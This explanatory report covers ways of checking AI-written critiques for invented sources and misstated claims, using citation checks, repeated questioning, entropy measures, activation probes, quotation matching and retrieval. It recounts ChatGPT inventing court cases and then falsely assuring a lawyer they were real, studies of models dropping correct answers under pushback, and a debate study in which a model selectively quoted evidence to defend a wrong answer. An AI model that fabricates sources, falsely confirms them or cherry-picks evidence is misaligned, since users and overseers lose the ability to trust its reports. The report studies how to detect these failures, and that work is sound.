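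Real grey literature often includes details that can be checked. RHD Action's report on benzathine penicillin lists the doctor who oversaw it, a dozen contributors, the foundation that paid for it and an address for enquiries. WHO alerts include such details more consistently. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°3/2026* (2026) gives a date, a reference number, the name of the falsified cancer drug, the number of batches and the two countries that reported them.

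A model can make up all of these details as easily as a DOI, so having many of them doesn't show that the item is real. They do give the checker more chances to catch a fake. If the critique had cited "WHO Medical Product Alert No 3/2024" for falsified benzathine penicillin, WHO's list of alerts would have shown that No 3/2024 is about oxymorphone, a painkiller. The checker should then search the list for the drug's name as well, in case the alert is real and only the number is wrong.

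A small departure from the usual format is weak evidence that an alert is fake. The reference numbers on the WHO's 2023 alerts include the letters ISF, for the Incidents and Substandard/Falsified Medical Products team, while those on its 2026 alerts have MSC in the same position. A checker who knew only the older format might mistake a genuine 2026 alert for a forgery.

If nobody replies, or the critique gives no details to follow up, the checker should mark the item as unconfirmed and record which lists they searched and whom they asked. "Evidence Action and two district water offices know of no such group" is more useful than "appears to be fabricated" because the next reader can see who has already been asked and continue the search.

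## Can the model itself reveal that it invented a source?

The quickest way to check a doubtful source is to ask the model that cited it. When GiveWell's staff asked about the focus groups and the WHO alerts, the model answered both times that it could not substantiate the claim. But chatbots have also said that sources they had just made up were real, and they sometimes withdraw correct answers.

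### A false assurance in court

The best-known false assurance comes from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawsuit against an airline. A federal court in New York considered whether to punish lawyers who had cited nonexistent judicial decisions. One of them, Schwartz, had used ChatGPT to look for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing it. He asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. The judge wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

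According to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, "Varghese", was real, what its source was, and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, but "Varghese" and five other decisions did not exist.

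ChatGPT's assurance was false, but it isn't clear that it misled him. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked ChatGPT before giving the cases to the court. He later declared that he had asked only after the court ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, when he already suspected that "Varghese" was fake. The judge treated these shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

Longer excerpts from the cases contained more inventions. ChatGPT's text for "Varghese" starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes an Anish Varghese who was denied boarding on a flight. It also cites several other decisions that do not exist. The extra detail made the case easier to expose, because the docket number belonged to one real case and the page reference to another. Follow-up questions are useful because they can draw out checkable details like these.

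The chatbot in that case dates from early 2023, but later versions can make the same mistake. The librarian Tay found that the free version of ChatGPT confirmed that a nonexistent education paper was real. A model's statement that a source exists is therefore almost no evidence that it does.

### Retractions of correct answers

A model's admission that it cannot support a source would be strong evidence if models admitted this only when they were wrong. Researchers have tested how models respond to doubt, but mostly on quiz questions with known answers, not on citations.

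In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions without access to search or other tools, then asked "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2's correct answers fell from 133 to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132 and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 174. A retraction therefore means more from some models than from others. These scores are net totals, so they could hide answers that changed in both directions.

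In other experiments, pushback was more likely to make models abandon a correct answer than fix a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model with four kinds of pushback, including simple doubt and appeals to authority or emotion. Pushback turned correct answers into wrong ones about 42% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama, but turned wrong answers into correct ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry on short factual questions. Challenges without evidence made models drop correct answers, but neither challenging a model nor asking it again fixed wrong ones.

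Giving the model a reason to doubt its answer can be just as disruptive. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed the model an argument for a wrong option, without saying that anyone disagreed. The seven models dropped the correct answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 23.4% of the time. When the prompt added that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models might change their answers less often in ordinary use.

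GiveWell recommends pushing back on a model's weak arguments. These results suggest that doing so could also make the model abandon a sound objection or a real source. A neutral question, such as "Which organisation ran the focus groups, and where is the report?", is safer than telling the model that the groups look fake. Pasting a denial from one chat into another is also risky, because the model may accept it just as GPT-5.1 accepted arguments attributed to itself.

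None of these experiments measured how often models withdraw genuine references, and withdrawing a source differs somewhat from changing a quiz answer. Suppose a critique cites 100 sources, 20 of them invented. When questioned, the model withdraws 16 of the invented sources and 20 of the 80 real ones. Only 16 of the 36 withdrawn sources (44%) are invented. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a withdrawal is a reason to search for the source and not proof that it is fake.

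### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested indirect questioning, a method that does not rely on the model admitting anything. They borrowed it from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They asked the model in several fresh sessions who wrote the cited work. The names should stay the same if the model learned them in training and vary if it has to make them up.

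The researchers asked three times, then had the model rate how far each pair of answers overlapped, from 0 to 1. The agreement score is the average of the three ratings:

$$A = \frac{o_{12} + o_{13} + o_{23}}{3}$$

Here $o_{12}$ is the overlap between the first and second answers, and so on. In the reading-glasses example, a user asks three times who wrote the invented trial, "Spectacle abandonment among rural pupils". The model answers "Okello and Brandt", "Okello and Hoang" and "Farah and Singh". The first two answers share one name out of two, an overlap of 0.5, and the other pairs share none, so the score is 0.17. For Mensah and Lindqvist's paper, which is real within the example, the model gives both correct names twice and "Mensah and Berg" once. The overlaps are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.67.

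The researchers asked each model for 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They labelled a title as fabricated if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing. These labels matched those of each of four human experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. By this rule, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles.

Accuracy here is measured by the AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen fabricated title as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For GPT-4, indirect questioning scored 0.88, and asking directly ten times whether the work existed scored 0.89 with the best of three wordings. Repeating a direct question and counting the answers is therefore more informative than the single exchange in *Mata v. Avianca* suggests. Indirect questions did better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the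 two methods worked best for every model. Neither method worked well on the smaller Llama models.

An AUC does not tell a user how many mistakes to expect at a particular cut-off. But the paper also lists agreement scores for 30 fabricated and 30 real titles from each of two models, which allows a count:

| Model | Rule for flagging a title | Fabricated titles flagged (of 30) | Real titles wrongly flagged (of 30) |
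|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Agreement below 0.5 | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | No agreement at all | 26 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Agreement below 0.5 | 29 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | No agreement at all | 23 | 8 |

(One of GPT-4's supposedly fabricated titles has an identical match in the paper's own list, so it is probably real and the counts are slightly off.)

For GPT-4, flagging only titles with no agreement is clearly the better rule. If 20% of references were fabricated, about 76% of the titles it flagged would be fabricated, compared with 43% for the 0.5 cut-off. But the samples are small, the models are now three years old, and the better rule is easy to pick after seeing the scores. Someone using a current model should first test the method on a few references they know are real and a few titles they made up.

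A real work fails the test when the model can produce its title but not its authors. GPT-4, for example, scored zero for "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing", which is a real work. Critics tend to need obscure sources, so this error is probably more common in critiques than in general reading lists.

Invented works pass when their titles suggest an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research". If Mensah and Lindqvist dominated research on pupils' glasses, a model might credit them with the invented trial every time.

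Agrawal and colleagues say their method is only partially reliable and too expensive to be practical, and they accept that searching publication indexes would be more accurate. For a journal article, looking up the title is also quicker than questioning the model in three separate conversations. Indirect questioning could be more useful for evidence that no index lists, such as the Kenya and Malawi focus groups. A user could ask in fresh sessions which organisation ran the groups, how many people took part and what they said. The researchers suggest extending the method to such details but did not test this.

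A model would probably also give inconsistent answers about a real focus group that its training text never mentioned. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence of whether the focus group took place, but they do suggest that the model was not recalling the group from its training text when it wrote the critique. If the group turned out to be real, the citation would have been correct by luck.

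This reasoning holds only when the model writes without source material. GiveWell's critic had a literature overview and internal documents, and a fresh session without those documents could not repeat a detail that came from them. The user should search the supplied material before questioning the model.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Comparing author lists is one case of a broader approach, in which software generates an answer several times and measures how much the versions differ. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues developed, groups the answers by meaning, so "two-thirds stopped wearing them" and "67% gave up their glasses" count as the same answer. Simple text matching would treat them as a disagreement.

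Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, calculated it from ten answers to the same prompt. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged which answers meant the same thing, putting two together if each implied the other. The software then computed

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If all ten differ, it is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms.

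Suppose someone asks a model ten times what share of pupils stopped wearing their glasses in Okello and Brandt's trial, which the model invented. If four answers mean two-thirds, three mean half, two mean a quarter and one means a tenth, the entropy is 1.28, which is high enough to be suspicious. If nine answers mean two-thirds and one means half, the entropy is only 0.33, which would not raise suspicion.

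Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary, not whether they are true, so it misses any invention that the model repeats consistently. GPT-4's false attribution to Hillier and Lieberman would score 0. A nonexistent paper that the model had memorised because real authors cited it, like the hardware-security paper that *GhostCite* describes, would also score 0. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help, because the extra answers would repeat the same error.

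Agreement can also be misleading in long texts because, once a critique has mentioned "a trial by Okello and", the next name depends partly on what the model has already written. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the source is invented, since a sentence that introduces "a study of school glasses" could continue with any of several real studies.

These problems may explain why the measure worked better on trivia questions than on long answers. For the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), the AUC was 0.91 on trivia, 0.72 on long factual texts and 0.65 on long medical answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, it was 0.81, 0.71 and 0.60. A critique is more like the long texts than the trivia.

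When asked directly to spot their own errors, the models showed a similar drop in performance from trivia to long texts. The researchers took a sentence from a finished answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for trivia but between 0.58 and 0.68 for long texts, which is not much better than guessing. Training the models for this task improved the results only slightly. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers left out sentences that mixed true and false details.

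### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The earlier finding that some internal components respond to familiar names suggests that activations might help detect invented names. Obeso and colleagues trained a small program, called a probe, to detect them from the activations while the model was writing.

They prompted several open models to write long answers full of names, dates and references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. From these labels, the probe learned a weight for each activation. For a piece of text $i$ with activations $\mathbf{h}_i$, it computes

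$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A name usually spans several pieces of text, and the probe gives the whole name the score of its most suspicious piece. An invented surname can therefore trigger a warning as soon as the model writes it, with no search and almost no extra computing.

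On long factual texts from the 70-billion-parameter model, this simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also made small adjustments to the model, reached 0.90. At a false positive rate of 10%, the stronger version detected 72% of the invented details, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. If 20% of the names and other details in a critique were invented, about 64% of the details it flagged would actually be invented.

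Much of the remaining error may come from the labels. When the researchers inserted 904 known errors into texts based on Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. They also labelled details as hallucinated when Claude could not verify them. This is a serious limitation for critiques, because a real focus group that left no trace on the web would have received the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels may therefore flag obscure evidence as well as false evidence.

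The method targets invented names, dates and figures, not false links between real ones, so it may miss a critique that cites a real survey for something the survey never measured.

Obeso and colleagues tried using the probe to stop the model before it finished a doubtful answer. On a set of difficult factual questions, this cut the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from about 549 to 95 per 1,000 questions, but it also cut correct answers from about 212 to 96. With the probe, the model declined to answer the remaining questions. The researchers do not consider the method reliable enough for practical use.

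A probe needs access to a model's activations, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't give to chat users. But probes trained on one open model also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An organisation with technical staff could therefore run a commercial chatbot's critique through an open model fitted with a probe. The experiment covered five open models, however, and the probes did worse on text from larger models. They might do worse still on critiques from the leading commercial systems.

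### With only a chat window

Someone without technical tools can still ask follow-up questions. They can also repeat a question in new chats and group the answers by eye, which gives a rough estimate of semantic entropy.

The new chats should not contain the critique, because the model could copy the details from it. The user should also turn off any feature that carries information over from earlier chats. The user should turn off web search too, since the model may otherwise repeat the same web page in several sessions. A model with search can help look for the source, but that is a different test. The question should leave out the detail it is meant to test. For the lens recall, "Which manufacturer's lenses did the health ministry recall?" is better than asking whether the ministry recalled a named company's lenses. If the model replies that it has no record of the recall, that counts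 as a disagreement with any session in which it names a manufacturer.

| Result | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model says the source is real | Almost nothing; somebody still has to find the source |
| The model says it cannot support the claim | Do not rely on the source unless a search finds it, but do not call it fabricated yet |
| New chats give conflicting details | The model probably did not remember the source, so the citation is no evidence unless the source turns up in the supplied documents or a search |
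| New chats give the same details | The source is somewhat more likely to be real, and the details give the user something to look up |

Three or four new chats are enough to show obvious disagreement between the answers. After that, the user would do better to contact the health ministry or the organisation that supposedly ran the focus group.

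## How can one check that a document says what the critique claims?

A support check compares a critique's claims with the document they describe, whether that is a cited source or the report under review. It has four steps:

1. Split the critique into single claims.
2. Set aside opinions, because no passage can prove or disprove them.
3. Find the passages in the document that bear on each remaining claim.
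4. Decide whether they support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.

Checking a critique against its source means separating factual claims from opinions, which takes some care. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split peer reviews into individual claims of five kinds: restatements of the paper's facts, evaluations, suggestions, questions to the authors and meta-commentary. Because they were testing whether a machine had written the review, they ignored the restatements and compared the judgements. A support check needs the restatements most, but the other kinds can contain factual claims too. For example, a reviewer who asks why the authors chose a threshold of 0.5 is also claiming that they chose 0.5.

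The checker should use the version of the document that the critic read. If authors correct a number after the review, a comment that was right at the time will look false when checked against the final paper. Duarte and colleagues collected the papers as first submitted for this reason.

### A complaint about data the report never used

GiveWell found that its AI critics frequently objected to data or methods it does not use. A critique might question the reliability of a data source that isn't in GiveWell's models. GiveWell doesn't name such a source, so this example is invented: "GiveWell overestimates the benefit of bed nets because it takes its mortality figures from household surveys, in which parents often misremember when a child died."

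The sentence contains three claims. The first is that GiveWell takes its mortality figures from household surveys, and the checker can verify this in GiveWell's documents. The second, that parents misremember dates, is about surveys in general and needs outside evidence. The third, that GiveWell overestimates the benefit, is a conclusion from the other two.

GiveWell's write-up says that many of the bed-net model's parameters come from a 2018 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Pryce and colleagues. This makes the first claim doubtful but doesn't contradict it, because the mortality figure could still come from a different source. The right verdict at this point is "not addressed". The checker then has to find the source of the mortality figure in GiveWell's public spreadsheet. If it is the meta-analysis, the spreadsheet contradicts the claim, and the objection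 fails even if parents remember dates badly.

The conclusion could still be true for another reason. GiveWell points out that 18 of the 23 studies in the meta-analysis took place before 2000, and it is unsure whether its adjustments account for everything that has changed since. The support check removes only the argument about surveys.

The mistake may also arise because GiveWell's spreadsheet models span several sheets that are difficult to feed into AI tools, so a critic may have to guess where a number comes from. An automatic checker that receives only the written report can't correct a wrong guess.

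The procedure is the same for an outside source. The national survey in the reading-glasses critique only counted how many pupils owned glasses, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that pupils abandon them. The verdict is "not addressed", and the critic needs either a different source or a weaker claim.

### Planting errors in real reviews

HalluPeer, a collection of peer reviews built by Lin and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on whether software can check a critique's claims against the document. It covers 38,063 human-written reviews of 12,000 papers from ICLR (2019–2024) and NeurIPS (2021–2024). The researchers needed reviews with known errors, so they planted the errors themselves.

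Three language models divided the nine broad types of error into narrower ones, and people then checked those for overlaps, which left 205 types, such as giving a cited work the wrong year. To avoid reviews that were already faulty, Qwen3-32B, one of the three models, kept only reviews whose main points had been adopted in the conference's summary of the reviews. Software then matched sentences with suitable errors, so that only a sentence containing a number could receive a wrong number. Qwen3-32B rewrote each chosen sentence to include the error.

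The same model also compared the new sentence with the original, and the software discarded the new one if the meaning had not changed. This test is weak because a sentence can change its meaning without becoming false, so some of the labels are probably wrong. For example, if "the gains are modest" became "the gains are negligible", the new sentence would pass as a planted error, although a fair reader of the paper might agree with it.

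### Results on altered reviews

Lin and colleagues asked each system whether a review, or a single sentence, contained an error. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of faulty items the system flags and $FN$ the number it misses. $FP$ is the number of sound items it flags and $TN$ the number it leaves alone. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

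The results on NeurIPS 2024 reviews were:

| System | MCC, whole reviews | MCC, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| True-NLI | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| seNtLI-style checker | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| RefChecker | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt only | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.87 |

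The first four are specialised verifiers, programs built to judge whether a text supports a statement. (This RefChecker is unrelated to the reference-checking tool of the same name.) On whole reviews they did hardly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues think this is because the verifiers were trained on short, general texts, whereas a claim in a review may depend on several sections of a technical paper.

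GPT-5.2's score on whole reviews shows why MCC is useful here. The model flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision was only 55%. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews, it therefore also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. Its F1, a common measure that combines precision with the share of faulty items found, was 0.68. A program that flagged every review would get an F1 of 0.67 but an MCC of 0.

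All but one of the systems did better on single sentences, which is a good reason to check a critique claim by claim. But false alarms add up over a long text. Judging by its results, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about 16% of sound sentences. The average review in HalluPeer has 27 sentences, so GPT-5.2 would raise about four false alarms in an error-free review of that length. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B would average a little under one.

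A search for the relevant passages can also miss them. Some of the systems received only passages that a search program had picked because they shared words with the review. One prompt required Qwen3-32B to list the strongest evidence for and against a claim before deciding. With this prompt, its MCC on whole reviews was 0.26 when it had the full paper and 0.15 when it had the selected passages. On single sentences the two scores were almost equal, and a simpler prompt with worked examples did about as well with either input. If the document is short enough to give the model in full, there is little reason to risk leaving out the relevant passage.

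The large gains came from fine-tuning, or further training, on altered reviews. Even a 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin. These models may have learned to recognise the style of a planted error and barely consulted the paper. Lin and colleagues tested this by having Mistral and Llama models plant the errors instead, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did about as well as before. This rules out dependence on one model's habits, but all three models that planted errors followed the same instructions, so their errors could still sound alike. Running the detector without the paper would show how much it relies on wording.

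### Twenty errors in 1,161 real reviews

Lin and colleagues also tested the detectors on errors that reviewers had made themselves. Without seeing any detector's output, two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews alongside the submitted papers and found an error in 20 of the reviews (1.7%). The fine-tuned detectors had trained only on altered ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Faulty reviews found (of 20) | Sound reviews wrongly flagged (of 1,141) | Precision |
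|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found every faulty review, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. That rate sounds tolerable until one applies it to 1,141 sound reviews, which gives 252 false alarms. Only 20 of the 272 flagged reviews had an error, a precision of 7%. In general,

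$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of reviews that are faulty, $r$ is the share of those that the detector finds, and $f$ is its false positive rate. When $\pi$ is as low as 1.7%, the second term in the denominator dominates unless $f$ is tiny.

AI-written critiques probably misreport the research more often than these human reviewers did, so a flag would be more likely to be correct. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 53% if 20% of critiques contained such an error, and 82% if 50% did.

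Finding 20 out of 20 faulty reviews also doesn't prove that a detector misses almost none, since one that finds only 86% would get a perfect score on 20 about one time in twenty. GPT-OSS-120B found all 20 with no special training, but it also flagged a third of the sound reviews. The test scored whole reviews, so a detector got credit for flagging a faulty review even if it objected to the wrong sentence.

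For most users, Claude Opus 4.7 would be the better choice. It missed three faulty reviews, but 17 of its 20 flags were right. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. A person would then have to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161, or about 14 for each real error. If Opus made the final decision and judged each review as it did in the test, the first screen would save computing costs, but the combination would find at most the 17 faulty reviews that Opus finds alone.

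Lin and colleagues found a similar precision in a separate inspection. They ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS 2024 reviews and checked 200 consecutive flags, of which 11 (5.5%) were genuine errors. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had repeated exaggerated claims from the paper itself. A true support check should pass such claims, because the paper does make them. These false alarms suggest that the detector partly responds to how a sentence sounds, as one would expect if the worry about planted errors is right.

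The genuine errors also show how hard it can be to separate factual claims from opinions. One reviewer asked why the authors had set a confidence threshold at 0.5. The paper gives 0.2, so anyone who opens it can confirm the mistake. Another reviewer praised a method as broadly applicable to various domains. The experts counted this as an error because the paper tested only image-generating models, but another checker might have treated it as an opinion.

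HalluPeer covers only machine-learning conferences, and Lin and colleagues warn that their detectors may not work in other fields without adaptation. Each planted error changes a single sentence, while a critic who misunderstands a study may get a whole paragraph wrong. Humans wrote the original reviews, so the tests don't show how well the detectors would catch the mistakes AI critics typically make, such as attacking a data source that the report never used. HalluPeer also compares reviews only with the submitted paper, so it doesn't test whether an outside study exists or supports the reviewer's point.

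### Matching quotations

A simple text search would have exposed another of the 11 genuine errors, because it was in a direct quotation. A reviewer accused a paper on modelling opponents in games of contradicting itself, and quoted two sentences that both mentioned the "minimax" strategy. In the first of them, the paper actually has "maximax".

If a critic has to quote the passage behind each claim, software can automatically check that the quotation appears in the document. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in experiments with the models of that time. A judge answered a question about a science-fiction story without reading it. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for opposite answers and put their quotations between markers. Software then searched the story for an exact match to each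 quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw which quotations had passed and was told to trust only those.

Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. The debaters' quotations seem to have been important to this improvement. When the researchers banned quotations and allowed only arguments, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The model judged most accurately when it saw only quotations.

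Labelling a quotation as unverified does not stop everyone from believing it. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes relied on unverified quotations despite their instructions, so it is safer to withhold an unmatched quotation from readers until somebody has looked at it.

Automatically deleting a quotation that fails the match would be too harsh, because a small difference can make a genuine quotation fail. In the paper on games, a reference number follows the word "strategy". If a critic copied the sentence correctly but left out the number, the match would fail, since removing punctuation deletes the brackets and leaves the digit in the paper's text. Words that a PDF splits across two lines can cause the same problem. Software can show the closest passage next to the failed quotation, so that a person can see whether the difference is a stray digit or a changed word.

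A quotation can also be exact and still mislead. Suppose the charity's report states that "half the pupils stopped wearing their glasses within three months" in a pilot, then explains that the charity changed the frames and that nine in ten pupils in the main trial wore theirs all year. A critique that quotes only the first statement would pass the match but misrepresent the programme.

Khan and colleagues observed this kind of selective quotation. In a variant of their experiment called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, and the judge could at most ask it questions. When the answer was wrong, the model often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided passages that disproved it. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies but only 12% of debates, where an opponent could quote what the other side had left out. In about three-quarters of the wrong consultancy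 judgements, the model was defending the wrong answer and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from it.

The checker should read the paragraphs around each quotation for contrary evidence. A second model can help by searching for the strongest contrary passage, and the software can check that this quotation also appears in the document. If the second model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no such passage exists. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, and the story often contained a passage that would have won the argument. The stories were only about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Khan and colleagues leave open how well the method would work for a scientific question where the evidence is spread over many publications.

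Quotation can't confirm a claim that something is missing, because there is no passage to quote. Suppose the critique says that the charity's study had no comparison group. The charity can refute this by quoting one sentence from its report about the forty comparison schools. But if the claim were true, a checker could confirm it only by reading the whole report, including the appendices. A keyword search for "comparison group" might miss a paragraph about "control schools".

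## How far does retrieval remove fabricated sources?

The checks described so far examine a finished critique, whereas retrieval-based grounding gives the model documents to write from. This prevents most fabricated sources, and one strict design prevents nearly all of them. But models still often cite real documents for claims that the documents don't support. These findings come from research reports and medical answers, not critiques.

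### From the query to the citation

Engineers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most systems follow roughly these steps:

1. The model turns the task into search queries. For the reading-glasses critique, one might be "do pupils keep wearing free glasses".
2. Software compares each query with an index of documents, which it has usually cut into short passages.
3. It ranks the passages and keeps the best few.
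4. It places those passages in the model's prompt, next to the instructions and the report under review.
5. The model writes its text.
6. The model, or a separate program, attaches citations to the sentences.

Many systems search by meaning as well as by shared words. They represent the query and every passage as lists of numbers, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, and score each pair by

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

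which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The ranking step then keeps, say, the ten passages with the highest scores. Unless the designers set a minimum score, it keeps ten even when none of them is any use.

OpenScholar is an open-source system that answers scientific questions in this way. *Now in Nature* (2026), a short account by Ai2, one of the two institutions that built OpenScholar, describes a collection of 45 million open-access papers with an index of passages from their full text. The developers first tried giving a model Google's search results. The model sometimes cited papers of little relevance, relied on a single paper or used a blog post, so they switched to a collection of papers.

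A deep-research agent, such as the ChatGPT feature that GiveWell used, repeats the cycle many times, using the results of each search to choose the next, and then writes a long report with citations.

### Where invention gets back in

Suppose nobody has measured how many pupils abandon free glasses. The search still returns its ten best passages, perhaps including one from Mensah and Lindqvist's paper on spectacle wear and one from the survey of how many pupils own a pair. The model should write that the search found no evidence on abandonment. But it has been asked for objections, and its training lets it easily write a plausible sentence about a trial, so it may write one from memory.

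The order of writing and citing matters too. Some systems write the text first and look for sources afterwards. If the model has invented the claim that two-thirds of pupils gave up their glasses, the search for a source will probably find Mensah and Lindqvist, whose paper is on the right subject. The critique then cites a real paper for an invented number. A reader who clicks the link sees a title about pupils and glasses, and may well not check the number.

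If a system doesn't restrict citations to the retrieved passages, the model can also generate a reference from memory, as it would any other text. It may have ten real passages in its prompt and still cite "Okello and Brandt (2023)", which appears in none of them.

Dead links give some indication of how often systems with search still make up web addresses. An address copied from search results will sometimes lead to a page that has since disappeared, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, will often have a copy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports around 110 dead links in total in answers from four OpenAI models with search, and the archive had no copy of any of them. The researchers think these models may have been generating addresses without taking them from search results, though they could not look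 inside the systems to confirm it.

### Citing passages by number

In a stricter design, the model never writes references itself. Tay, the librarian who traced the origin of ghost records, describes one version. Every passage in the database has a unique identifier, which the search returns with the passage, and the model may cite only by identifier. Ordinary software, not a language model, then checks that each cited identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the full reference from the database.

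In the glasses example, the passage from Mensah and Lindqvist might arrive in the prompt as P-17. The model writes "Many pupils did not wear their glasses to school [P-17]", and the software fills in the authors, title, journal and year. If the model writes [P-99] and the search returned no such passage, the software rejects the citation. In symbols, the rule is

$$C \subseteq R$$

where $C$ is the set of identifiers the model cites and $R$ is the set the search retrieved. A nonexistent source can then reach the reference list only if the database itself contains a false record.

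Model developers offer related features. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) briefly mentions one, Anthropic's Citations API, which returns references to particular characters in a supplied document. A reader can go straight to the cited words instead of searching a long report for them.

Tay believes that academic search tools have largely solved the problem of nonexistent references, and cites a 2023 thesis in which early versions of Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace fabricated none. The remaining mistakes, such as a wrong year, usually come from errors in the underlying database.

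The rule controls the citation marker but not the sentence before it, so a critique could still describe an invented source. For example, the model could write "A trial by Okello and Brandt found that two-thirds of pupils gave up their glasses [P-17]". Because P-17 is a valid identifier, the software would attach Mensah and Lindqvist's reference to the invented trial. A developer could reduce this risk by having the software flag any author name, study or figure in the sentence that doesn't appear in the cited passage.

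Identifiers can also point to something other than a source. In MS-Agent, an open-source deep-research system, one of several models writes notes for the others. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* that the system's final reports sometimes cite the number of an internal note instead of a source document. Only identifiers of original documents should count as valid.

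### The same model with and without retrieval

Without retrieval, GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations in a comparison with OpenScholar, according to the University of Washington's release *In a study AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). OpenScholar, which retrieves papers, cited sources as accurately as human experts did, but the release gives no fabrication rate for it. The benefit of retrieval depends a good deal on the task, because GPT-4o fabricated only 20% of its citations in the mental-health reviews that Linardon and colleagues tested.

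The developers also asked 16 scientists to compare AI answers with answers written by experts. The scientists preferred GPT-4o's answer 32% of the time when it worked alone and 70% of the time when it used OpenScholar's retrieval and citation procedure. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the procedure. However, the scientists may have preferred an answer because it covered more or read better, as well as because its citations were sound.

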